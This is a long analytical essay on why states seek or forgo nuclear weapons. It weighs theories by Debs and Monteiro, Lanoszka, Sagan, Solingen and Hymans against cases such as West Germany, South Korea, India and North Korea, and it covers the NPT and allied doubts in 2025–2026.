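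A conventionally weak state would gain most from a bomb, but its enemies can also attack it most easily. An ally's protection makes a bomb less necessary, but it also shields a nuclear programme from attack. The table shows the theory's predictions for a state that faces a grave threat. The theory predicts that a state without such a threat will not want a bomb.

| Strength against its adversaries | No ally | An ally it doubts | An ally it trusts |
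|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Builds (Soviet Union) | Builds, unless the ally offers more protection | Does not want a bomb |
| Weak | Gives up or suffers an attack (Iraq) | Builds (Pakistan), unless the ally threatens to leave (Taiwan) | Does not want a bomb (Japan) |

The theory holds that there are few nuclear powers because few states have ever been both gravely threatened and safe enough from attack to finish a bomb. It also explains why many states start programmes and then stop, since a threat may fade or an enemy may make clear that it will attack.

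Money matters much less in Debs and Monteiro's theory than in Horowitz's. They think a state's opportunity to build the bomb depends on who would attack the programme. They argue that a frightened government will usually pay for the bomb, because even a few weapons do so much for its survival that demand hardly falls when the price rises. On this view, export controls mostly make the programme more expensive, and bad management of the kind Hymans describes matters because it gives enemies more time to strike. This is persuasive for states that already face a grave threat. But most states do not, and the cost could easily put off a government with only a mild interest in the bomb.

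The historical pattern fits the theory well. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state that built the bomb without a great-power protector. Of the eight states they study that had loose protection from a great power, six built weapons (China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea and Pakistan), while Sweden and Taiwan did not. Of the four close American allies they study, only France built them. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the proportions are not success rates. The "loose ally" category also covers very different relationships, from Israel's with the United States to North Korea's with China. It is also hard to judge how much a government trusted its protector without being influenced by what that government did next.

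### Why so many allies wanted a bomb

Many American allies have shown interest in nuclear weapons. Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) counts about thirty states that have at least considered them, more than half of which sided with the United States. By the 1970s, five of 14 NATO allies had considered nuclear weapons, compared with only one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy found that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued the bomb during the Cold War.

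These figures do not show that guarantees fail. The United States gave guarantees mainly to countries in danger, many of them industrial. Such countries would have been unusually likely to want a bomb anyway, just as people who take medicine are sicker on average than those who don't.

Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics on many countries with a study of South Korea. Contrary to Jo and Gartzke, they concluded that guarantees make recipients significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. Lanoszka, however, cites a stress test that found only a weak correlation between alliances and various measures of proliferation. A guarantee probably does lower the risk, but the statistics are too fragile to show by how much. They may also omit some cases in which guarantees failed. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, a review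 of Gerzhoy's work, notes that many datasets leave out West Germany.

Scholars also disagree about how a guarantee works. The usual view is that it reassures the ally, which then doesn't need a bomb. *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (Gerzhoy) argues that reassurance may not be enough, because a threatened state can never be sure that its protector's promise will last. The protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally if it builds a bomb and promise to stay if it stops. This should work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's forces.

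Lanoszka is more sceptical about threats. If an ally wanted a bomb because it feared abandonment, threatening to abandon it may make the problem worse. He thinks protectors do better to threaten an ally's economy or its supply of technology. He also thinks it is easier to prevent interest in a bomb than to end it. In his account, allies judge a promise chiefly by the number of American troops on their soil, more than by the American nuclear weapons stationed there. The statistical evidence on troops is unsettled. Lanoszka cites Dan Reiter's research as showing that deployments curb proliferation, while Debs and Monteiro cite the same research as showing that deployments make no difference.

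### West Germany

By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a joint nuclear weapons project with France and Italy, though it never ran a weapons programme of its own. In 1954 it had given up the right to make nuclear weapons on its own territory in return for sovereignty. Then, in July 1956, *The New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the US Army by a third. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years.

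A report of American troop cuts in Europe was enough to shake the alliance, even though President Eisenhower had decided against withdrawing divisions and the cuts never happened. Lanoszka argues that fear of such cuts, more than any new Soviet threat, drove West Germany towards the bomb. The timing supports him, since West Germany and the Soviet Union had restored diplomatic relations as recently as 1955. Still, a cut in American troops would hardly have mattered without the Soviet army nearby.

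Charles de Gaulle, who had just returned to power in France, cancelled the joint project in June 1958. West Germany did not try again, but for eleven years it avoided clearly promising never to. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the 1954 pledge held as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". Meanwhile the country built a large nuclear industry. In 1970 the political scientist George Quester estimated that within several years its power plants could produce enough plutonium for 200 bombs a year.

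The United States tried to satisfy West Germany by proposing the Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear force under joint control. Britain and France would not back it, the Soviet bloc denounced it as a way to give Germans the bomb, and President Johnson's administration had dropped it by early 1965. Gerzhoy argues that West German interest in nuclear weapons then revived, and that American threats, coupled with assurances, ended it.

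Lanoszka doubts that the United States had that much leverage. American troops cost it $749 million in foreign exchange in 1962 alone, which it could hardly afford. American officials pressed West Germany to offset this by buying American arms. They often struggled to get even that, so they could not easily add a demand about nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka attributes West Germany's decision to sign the NPT to domestic politics. Payne (2026) recounts in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* that Franz Josef Strauss led the opposition to the treaty because he feared it would limit Germany's options. Willy Brandt supported the treaty and signed it after becoming chancellor following the September 1969 election. But Brandt's victory cannot explain why earlier governments, which had refused to sign, had not built a bomb.

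The Soviet reaction more likely explains why West Germany did not build a bomb. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared a West German bomb. Debs and Monteiro think the United States opposed such a bomb so firmly because it might have dragged the whole alliance into war. West Germany could not have faced the Soviet Union alone, so it had to take American objections seriously.

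Miller argues that West Germany is a problem for Debs and Monteiro's theory. West Germany's only serious threat also threatened the United States, which gave the country perhaps the strongest commitment in American history, with hundreds of thousands of troops, a treaty and nuclear weapons on West German soil. Under the theory, a state with such an ally should not have wanted a bomb in the first place. Debs and Monteiro could answer that West Germany doubted the promise would last. But if even this guarantee counts as unreliable, it is hard to say in advance which guarantees would count as reliable.

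### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is the clearest case of an ally reacting to a US troop withdrawal. The United States announced the withdrawal in 1970 with little consultation, and South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme. Lanoszka links the two events closely, but his own table, which uses dates from Singh and Way, lists South Korean nuclear activity as starting in 1959. South Korea was still years from a bomb when the United States and nuclear suppliers forced it to back down. It ratified the NPT in 1975.

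In 1977 President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. A South Korean nuclear scientist then suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could prevent a weapons programme by giving South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had that umbrella and American nuclear weapons were on its territory. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal, but South Korea kept violating safeguards into the early 1980s.

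Debs and Monteiro credit renewed American guarantees for South Korea's restraint. Lanoszka stresses the country's economic dependence on the United States, and the earlier threats against its reactor program support his view. The United States used reassurance and pressure within a few years of each other, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

Taiwan's case better separates the effect of American protection from that of American pressure, because the protection was weakening. According to Lanoszka's table, Taiwan had a weapons programme from 1967 to 1977 and again in 1987 and 1988. The 1977 Wohlstetter study estimated that it was within a year of a bomb. During the 1970s the United States was improving relations with China, Taiwan's main enemy. Taiwan feared abandonment, but it was so much weaker than China that it needed what American support remained. Debs and Monteiro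 argue that this dependence let the United States coerce Taiwan into going without a bomb.

American pressure kept Taiwan from finishing a weapon, but it took repeated efforts. Taiwan evaded many of them and resumed work a decade after its first programme ended. The first programme was already under way when Richard Nixon became president in 1969, so the later American opening to China cannot explain why it began. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, is a more plausible cause.

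Miller argues that the American campaigns against the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes also deterred other countries from starting their own. Once the United States had shown that it would punish even its friends, others had good reason to expect sanctions if they sought a bomb. The United States had no such reputation before the 1970s, which may be why West Germany did not expect much pressure in the 1950s. Lanoszka replies that American officials worked quietly against both programmes to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments may not have known about the pressure. This weakens Miller's case but does not refute it, because foreign intelligence services and nuclear suppliers could still have learned a good deal. It is hard to prove that the threat of sanctions is what kept a country from starting a programme.

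### Britain and France

Britain began its bomb project in 1941, eight years before NATO gave it a formal American security guarantee. It then worked with the United States on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress cut off foreign access to American nuclear secrets. Britain continued alone and tested a bomb in 1952. Because the project began before the guarantee, Britain's case provides little evidence about whether a guarantee can prevent a state from starting a programme.

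France is a harder case for the reassurance view, because it was already a member of NATO when it decided in 1954 to build a bomb. Debs and Monteiro attribute the decision to France's wish for an independent foreign policy, with goals that the United States did not share. France withdrew from NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Badalassi and Gloriant argue that the bomb gave France less independence than the French believed, but West Germany, which had no bomb, felt its dependence on the United States keenly.

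France was much weaker than the Soviet Union, so the theory implies that a serious American threat to abandon France might have stopped it from building the bomb. The United States never put that kind of pressure on France, and both superpowers tolerated the French bomb. The United States also agreed to supply Britain with Polaris missiles, and Britain still relies on American technology to maintain its nuclear force. Britain and France, the two allies that built weapons, therefore faced much less determined opposition than West Germany, South Korea or Taiwan.

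By Lanoszka's classification, no other state with a formal American treaty guarantee has built a bomb; Pakistan and Israel, which did, had looser ties. This record is strong evidence that American alliances held back some capable states, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of protection from that of pressure. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) finds that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards the bomb despite their guarantees, so reassurance alone did not end their interest.

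### Allied doubts in 2025 and 2026

For seven decades, the United States has offered its partners nuclear protection in return for a promise not to seek the bomb, according to *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026). That bargain has come under review since Donald Trump's first administration. Some officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw now suggest that it might be acceptable, or even useful, for friendly states to have nuclear weapons. Albessard (2026) sees the main weakness of the nuclear umbrella as the allies' fear of abandonment, which recent American policy has made worse. On this view, a larger American arsenal would not help, because the allies' doubts are political.

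A survey conducted between November 2023 and March 2024 gives some idea of what such doubts might lead to. In it, 110 foreign-policy experts and officials in 16 European NATO countries rated their support for a national bomb from 1 to 5. Before they considered any scenarios, the average was 1.9, and Lithuania was the only country whose average reached the neutral score of 3. The overall average rose to 2.35 when respondents imagined that the United States had abandoned their country outright, and to 2.18 when they imagined that it had threatened to do so unless their country spent more on defence.

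Nearly half the respondents called the American alliance the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons. Yet most still opposed getting a bomb when they imagined losing American protection. International norms and national identity also ranked high among their reasons, so other restraints may remain if the guarantee ends. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and experts may answer differently in a real crisis. Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate their interest in a bomb, since that might discourage the United States from leaving. If they did exaggerate, losing American protection would increase support for a bomb even less than their answers suggest.

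South Korea looks less settled. In a similar survey of its elites in 2024, 53 percent opposed a South Korean bomb, but a majority said they would favour one under an "America First" administration that belittled allies and pulled back from them. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. KEI's *America's Nuclear Red Line* (2025) describes a poll which found that American voters remain broadly opposed to letting allies such as South Korea build nuclear weapons.

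European governments can also seek nuclear protection without building their own bombs. In March 2025 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, renewed his 2020 offer to discuss how French nuclear weapons might protect other European countries. Chevreuil (2025), in *European Deterrence at a Crossroads*, thinks the offer carries much more weight since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* describes a German debate about sharing arrangements with France and Britain, alongside heavy spending on missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sharing would require Germany to trust another country's promise of protection, and France built its own bomb partly because it would not rely on such a promise from the United States.

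Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that a partly withdrawn guarantee could be more likely to lead to proliferation than one that has ended. If the United States left Poland entirely, Poland would be exposed to a Russian attack while it built a bomb. If some American troops stayed but Poland no longer trusted them to fight, it would have a motive to build a bomb and some protection while it did so. The United States could still threaten to remove the remaining troops, but that threat would be less effective against a government that already expected them to go.

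## Did norms, treaties and domestic politics hold states back?

Most of the European experts surveyed in 2023 and 2024 opposed a national bomb even when they imagined losing American protection. Their answers suggest that more matters than fear of an enemy and trust in an ally. Some researchers study who inside a country gains from a bomb and whether owning one brings prestige or disgrace. Others study whether the promises governments made in the NPT changed what they did.

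### Sagan's three models

Sagan (1996) compared three explanations in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* In the security model, states build nuclear weapons to meet a foreign threat. In the domestic politics model, they build them because scientists, officers or politicians benefit from the programme. In the norms model, governments build or abstain according to what they think a modern, legitimate state should do.

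Sagan thought most scholars had accepted the security model too easily. Much of their evidence came from leaders, who naturally say that they acted in the national interest. The rest came from timing. Sagan objected, as Horowitz later did, that scholars often start from the decision and work back to a threat that would explain it. Sagan wanted researchers to examine how governments had reached their decisions.

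In the domestic politics model, a nuclear weapons programme often begins with laboratory scientists who want money and interesting work. They look for allies in the armed forces, and together they persuade politicians that the danger is grave and the bomb affordable. A foreign threat makes their case easier to argue but doesn't produce a programme by itself. Sagan admitted that nobody had worked out when such coalitions form or win, so the model explains past decisions much better than it predicts new ones.

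### Why India waited ten years

China fought a war with India in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that India could test one in four or five years, but India did not do so until 1974. Sagan argued that if fear of China had driven the decision, India would have started a crash programme or looked hard for a nuclear protector, and he found that it did neither consistently.

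Indian leaders spent much of the decade arguing about whether to build nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of an estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the nuclear programme, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but he left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (Solingen 1994) cites an estimate that a weapons programme would need three-quarters of the outlay in India's proposed five-year plan. These estimates probably covered different things, but the range was so wide that politicians could find a figure to support what they already wanted. Shastri's hesitation is some evidence for Horowitz's emphasis on cost, but not very strong evidence, because a scientist who worked on the project recalled that Shastri disliked atomic explosions of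 any kind.

Shastri compromised by letting the scientists prepare for a "peaceful" explosion. Bhabha's successor stopped that work, and after that successor died in 1971 the scientists lobbied Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister. She approved the test on the advice of a few aides and scientists. Her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and nobody asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their war plans. Gandhi was facing a recession, riots and a railway strike, and her popularity had fallen to a record low. It rose by a third in the month after the test, although the pollsters attributed part of the rise to her crackdown on the strike.

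Farago defends the security model against this account. Citing the political scientist Sumit Ganguly, he reports that Shastri did ask the superpowers for nuclear guarantees, while telling Bhabha to shorten the time India would need to build an explosive. China threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan. Gandhi also failed to get satisfactory guarantees, and the United States pressured India during its 1971 war with Pakistan. Farago thinks these dangers settled the domestic argument in favour of the bomb's supporters.

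Farago's evidence weakens Sagan's claim that India made little effort to find a protector. It also explains why India kept its nuclear option open, but not why Gandhi left her defence officials out of the decision to test, or why India had no usable weapon until 1988. If India had tested because it feared a Chinese attack, it would probably have built an arsenal much sooner.

### Prestige in France and after the NPT

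Sagan explains how norms work by comparing nuclear weapons to national airlines. Some poor countries run an airline at a loss because their leaders believe a modern state should have one. He thinks France built the bomb for similar reasons, to regain the rank it lost when it was defeated in the Second World War and its empire declined.

France began secret weapons research in December 1954, and its defence ministry agreed to pay for a prototype in May 1955. Both steps came before the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw its troops from Egypt. In the usual security account, France learned from that crisis that it needed a bomb, but Britain already had one and had to withdraw too. Sagan also points out that Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway faced much the same Soviet threat as France and had the same American guarantee, but none of them built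 a bomb.

The comparison with France's neighbours is good evidence that the Soviet threat was not enough to explain the French programme. Sagan's direct evidence about prestige is weaker, because much of it comes from Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power more than three years after the programme began. Sagan also treats de Gaulle's doctrine of aiming nuclear weapons in all directions as a symbol of independence, but Hymans, in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls it textbook realism, since a state that expects today's friends to become enemies will prepare to deter everyone. Hymans criticises the security explanation, so he had no reason to favour this reading.

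Sagan argues that the NPT later changed what brought prestige. In the 1960s a new nuclear state joined France and China, whereas by the 1990s it would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. He thinks this helped persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Powerful states had to support the new norm before it could spread, much as the British navy had to enforce the ban on the slave trade, but the norm then constrained them too. In 1995 the Clinton administration stopped insisting on a right to leave the planned nuclear test ban after ten years, because its officials feared that other countries would see the demand as illegitimate and refuse to make the NPT permanent.

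### Trade and ruling coalitions

Solingen's domestic explanation is more specific than Sagan's. She divides ruling coalitions by what they want from the world economy. Liberalizing coalitions rely on exporters, large banks, finance ministries and skilled workers. Inward-looking coalitions rely on firms that compete with imports, state employees, nationalist or radical religious movements and sometimes the armed forces.

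A liberalizing government needs foreign markets, loans and technology, and since the 1970s a suspected weapons programme has put all three at risk. Such a programme would also give money and power to the state industries the government is trying to shrink. An inward-looking government has less foreign trade to lose and can use the bomb to appeal to nationalists. Solingen applies the argument only to states that considered the bomb after the first five had built theirs. She accepts that security rivalry almost fully explains why those five built it.

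She developed the argument in her book *Nuclear Logics* by comparing East Asia with the Middle East, and restates it in *Author's Response*. The leaders of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan relied on export-led growth to stay in power, and all three countries ended up without nuclear weapons. Middle Eastern leaders more often relied on protected markets and nationalism, and more of them sought a bomb. North Korea also fits the argument, because its rulers preached self-reliance and wanted nuclear weapons even while China and the Soviet Union protected them.

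Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also had American protection, so the regional comparison cannot easily separate the effect of trade from that of alliances. Solingen concedes that alliances can easily explain these cases. She replies that leaders chose the alliances because they wanted growth, and that their economic plans made them receptive to American pressure. That reply works better for Japan than for South Korea, whose alliance dates from 1953, eleven years before President Park Chung-hee turned towards the world economy. Park then began a weapons programme around 1970, in the middle of his export drive. Taiwan also sought a bomb while its exports were growing. Solingen's theory therefore better explains why these governments gave in to American pressure than why they started their weapons programmes.

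In statistical studies, Singh and Way found the link to trade that Solingen's theory predicts, but Kroenig found no such effect. Solingen objects that trade ratios are a poor guide to a coalition's aims, which weakens both results but isn't evidence for her theory. A fairer test would classify each coalition by its supporters and economic programme, without looking at its nuclear policy, and then check whether the outward-looking ones held back from seeking nuclear weapons.

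### How leaders see their nation

Before his 2012 book on why nuclear programmes fail, Hymans studied why leaders start them. He argues that nobody can reliably calculate the consequences of getting the bomb, which might deter an enemy, provoke one or drive away an ally. He concludes that leaders who choose it must be moved by emotion, usually a combination of fear and pride.

He expects this combination in leaders he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their nation as having little in common with an important foreign rival and as at least that rival's equal. He measured these attitudes by analysing how leaders described the outside world in their major speeches.

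Hymans tested the method on 30 years of speeches by Australian prime ministers. Two scored as oppositional nationalists. John Gorton was the only prime minister who tried to get a bomb, and William McMahon tried to stop him. Hymans calls Gorton's score a striking success for the method, but one correct prediction and one false positive are weak evidence. The result does show how much can depend on who holds office, since Australia's wealth and neighbours changed little between the two men's governments.

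### When danger overrides a norm

Farago uses Iran to argue that governments abandon norms when they are frightened enough. After the 1979 revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam and froze much of the Shah's nuclear programme. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, while the United States, the Soviet Union and others continued to help it. Iran began reviving the programme in 1984 and then bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, said the war had shown that moral teachings were "not very effective" once fighting became serious.

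The sequence of events supports Farago. However, the first steps in 1984 and 1985 involved power reactors and training, so they do not prove that Iran had already decided to seek a weapon. Rafsanjani's remark also shows that the norm depended partly on how other states behaved. Iran saw Iraq break the rule against chemical weapons with little punishment, so it had less reason to trust any similar rule.

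Farago's other main case is North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its programme. He attributes this to security too, because the regime needed economic help to survive, but that is a very broad definition of security. If states both seek and give up the bomb for security, and security includes rescuing the economy, his model can explain almost any decision. Sagan criticised this kind of backward reasoning. Farago is more convincing when he argues that threats often decide which domestic faction wins.

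### What the NPT offered its members

Under the NPT, members give up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. That promise, in Article VI, commits the five recognized nuclear powers only to negotiate in good faith towards disarming. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are at stake. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995 and meet about every five years to review it.

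Sagan shows several ways the treaty could restrain states. For example, two neighbours might each like to be the only one with a bomb, but know that the other would respond by building its own. Both would be better off abstaining if they could trust each other, and safeguards help by giving each some warning of cheating. The disarmament promise hardly matters on this reasoning, because American and Russian warhead numbers don't change what the neighbours fear from each other.

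The treaty could also affect politics within a country. It gives some officials careers that depend on compliance, and it lets opponents of the bomb argue that building one would break the country's word. Article VI matters more here, because supporters of the bomb can point out that the nuclear powers have not kept their own word. Solingen doubts that this failure is a main cause of proliferation, but she thinks it gives inward-looking politicians a useful excuse.

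### Did the treaty change behaviour?

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Their own 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to make a fairer comparison by matching members with non-members that had a similar estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty in a given year. According to CSIS, they put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members.

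The main objection is that governments choose whether to join the treaty. A country that never wanted a bomb loses little by signing, and its later restraint is no evidence of the treaty's effect. As in Kroenig's study, matching cannot fully correct for this, because no variable measures how much a government wants the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured difference between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but the difference in desire for a bomb could easily be large. Solingen notes that Japan took seven years to ratify, and suspects that many governments had decided against the bomb before they joined.

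A country's interest in nuclear weapons only partly explains whether it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several of the states that most wanted the weapons stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only after dismantling its bombs. But Iraq, Libya and Syria ran secret programmes while they were members, though none of them completed a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty probably made cheating riskier for such states, by bringing in inspectors and giving other governments a legal reason to act, even if it did not change what their leaders wanted. For the many members with little interest in a bomb, its main benefit may have been some assurance that their neighbours were not building one.

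### The treaty after the 2026 conference

The NPT review conference that ended in May 2026 could not agree on a final document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) reports that it deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences each had over a single regional issue. Six months later, in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, Khotcholava (2026) found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

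The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document, but members are still bound by their obligations, and neither failure had produced a new nuclear state by January 2026. Losing powerful backers would probably damage the treaty more. *The End of Inhibition* (Bell et al., 2023) argues that American pressure, international institutions and norms of restraint helped keep proliferation slow, but that a less favourable balance of power and political polarization in the United States are weakening all three. South Korea may show how far the norm can hold without that backing. It has belonged to the treaty since 1975 and depends heavily on trade, yet in an April 2023 poll cited by Farago, more than 56 percent of South Koreans favoured acquiring nuclear weapons.

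## How did North Korea build nuclear weapons while poor and isolated?

North Korea is the only state to have acquired nuclear weapons since 1990, though by most theories of proliferation it was unlikely to succeed. It was much poorer than Iraq or Libya, which had tried and failed. One family ran it as a personal dictatorship, its main enemy was the United States, and it had promised under the NPT not to build a bomb.

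### From Soviet training to the 1994 crisis

North Korean scientists began training at Dubna, a Soviet nuclear research institute, in 1956. The Soviet Union then supplied a small research reactor, which started up in the 1960s at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang. Around 1980 the North Koreans began building a larger reactor there on their own, following a 1950s design that Britain had made public. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which North Korea mines, so they needed neither an enrichment plant nor foreign fuel. It started up in 1986 and could generate only 5 megawatts of electricity, but it made enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year.

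North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 under Soviet pressure and in return for power reactors that the Soviet Union never delivered. By about 1990 the American government had concluded that North Korea was seeking a nuclear weapon, partly because it was testing sophisticated conventional explosives at Yongbyon. North Korea denied this and kept inspectors out until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused them access to two waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal just before it took effect.

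In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel, which held enough plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration prepared plans to strike Yongbyon, and Debs and Monteiro write that the crisis took Clinton to the brink of war. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and persuaded Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, to accept a freeze. Kim died the next month, and his son Kim Jong Il made the deal that October. Farago writes that he did so against the military's advice.

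Under this deal, the Agreed Framework, North Korea shut down the reactor and stopped building two much larger ones. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons plutonium. Both governments promised to move towards normal relations.

### The end of the freeze and the first test

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. The new power reactors fell far behind schedule, and the oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to fund it. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying centrifuge technology from Pakistan. After American officials confronted North Korea about the purchases in October 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, left the NPT in January 2003 and separated the plutonium from the fuel it had unloaded in 1994.

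The secret purchases broke the spirit of the deal, and no American president could have ignored them. But the centrifuges were years from producing weapons material, while ending the freeze gave North Korea enough plutonium for several bombs within months.

North Korea tested its first device on 9 October 2006. The explosion was equivalent to less than 1,000 tons of TNT, against about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea had reportedly told China to expect about 4,000. Talks among six countries led North Korea to shut its reactor again in 2007, and in June 2008 it reportedly declared 37 kilograms of plutonium. The talks then broke down over how to verify such claims. A second test, in May 2009, had a yield of a few thousand tons. Four more tests followed. The last, in September 2017, exceeded 100,000 tons, and North Korea called the device a hydrogen bomb.

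### What it built and what it bought

| Part of the programme | Origin | Role in the 2006 test |
|---|---|---|
| Early training and research reactor | Soviet Union | Gave scientists their first experience |
| Plutonium-producing reactor | Built at home from a published British design | Made the plutonium |
| Reprocessing plant | Built at home, drawing on published foreign work | Separated the plutonium |
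| Centrifuges | Pakistani design, with parts later made at home | None |

Soviet training probably mattered a good deal, because it produced the people who built Yongbyon. Kroenig does not count this training as sensitive assistance, and he dates Pakistani help from only 1997, when the plutonium plants already existed. North Korea therefore made its first bomb without the kind of help he considers so important.

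Help from A. Q. Khan's network mattered more for the size of the later arsenal. Montgomery reports that North Korea ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions showed they were meant for centrifuges, and he thinks better use of that intelligence could have constrained the programme. By about 2009 North Korea was probably making its own centrifuge parts, which left foreign governments fewer shipments to intercept. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

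### How many weapons does it have in 2026?

North Korea's arsenal has grown quickly. The institute estimated that it held about 60 warheads in January 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Other counts vary widely. In August 2026 President Trump said that North Korea had 57 weapons. The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told parliament the next day that the usual estimate was 80 to 120. Ahn later attributed this range to a private research institute, so it was not an official military assessment, according to Prokerala's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026).

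Most of the uncertainty comes from uranium. Satellites can see whether a reactor is running, so analysts can estimate plutonium fairly well. The yearbook from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, puts the stock at about 40 kilograms. The centrifuges that enrich uranium are harder to detect because they give off much less heat and fit inside ordinary buildings. The yearbook's estimate for highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 ranges from 330 to 1,860 kilograms.

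North Korea is still adding centrifuge space. In November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said workers had finished the outside of another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant in about six weeks (The Korea Times, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Analysts suspect that North Korea also enriches uranium at Kangson and Kusong. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so it relies on satellite images and published information.

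A warhead count is also a poor guide to which targets North Korea could hit. SIPRI finds no public evidence that North Korea has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. It also thinks only a few of the country's weapons are thermonuclear, the much more powerful type that includes the hydrogen bomb.

### Could a poor country afford it?

South Korea's main defence research institute estimated in 2022 that the North had spent between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion on nuclear weapons since the 1970s, excluding missiles. South Korea's central bank puts the North's national income at roughly $30 billion in recent years. Spreading the higher cost over 40 years gives a rough annual burden:

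$1.6 billion ÷ 40 years = $40 million a year, or about 0.13 percent of national income

Estimates of North Korea's income and of the cost of its nuclear programme are both unreliable. The country publishes no usable national accounts. South Korea's central bank estimates what the North grows, mines and manufactures and values it at South Korean prices, while United Nations estimates of the North's income have been little more than half as high. The programme's cost is just as uncertain, because the state sets engineers' wages and uses soldiers as builders, so much of the work has no market price.

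North Korea could afford the programme even if these estimates were far off. If the programme cost ten times the South Korean estimate and national income was half the central bank's figure, it would still take less than 3 percent of national income a year. American estimates have put total military spending at around a fifth of national income or more, so the nuclear programme could fit within the defence budget.

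Foreign currency was harder to find. In the late 1990s North Korea's exports earned less than $1 billion a year, so imported equipment was harder to afford than work done at home. Pakistan was buying North Korean missiles at the time, and many analysts think it paid partly in centrifuge technology. Hacking later brought in far more. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is close to the higher estimate of the entire nuclear programme's cost.

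The government could also keep spending for decades without answering to voters. The nuclear complex survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people.

### Does the case fit adoption-capacity theory?

North Korea illustrates Horowitz's point that nuclear equipment stays useful for decades. SIPRI reports that the country probably unloaded plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 2009, 2016 and 2018, more than twenty years after the reactor started up. The reactor's 1950s design did not make the plutonium any less useful for weapons.

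The timing of North Korea's program also supports the theory. Although North Korea is usually described as a poor country, it had a large heavy industry and was not especially poor by Asian standards when it began building the reactor around 1980. It built most of its plutonium plants before its economy collapsed in the 1990s. A theory based on industrial capacity can therefore explain its success better than one based on income per head.

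The cost figures are a bigger problem for Horowitz's theory, because if North Korea could pay for a bomb with at most a few percent of its income, cost cannot explain why so few countries built weapons after 1980. North Korea most needed about 25 years in which nobody forced it to stop, and neither of Horowitz's two variables covers that.

### Does it fit Hymans's account of bad management?

North Korea looks like the kind of state where Hymans expects a nuclear programme to fail. Its leaders reward loyalty, intervene in technical work and punish officials severely. The slow start and the weak first test fit his account well. He counts 29 years from the project's start to its first weapon, treating the second test rather than the first as the point of success.

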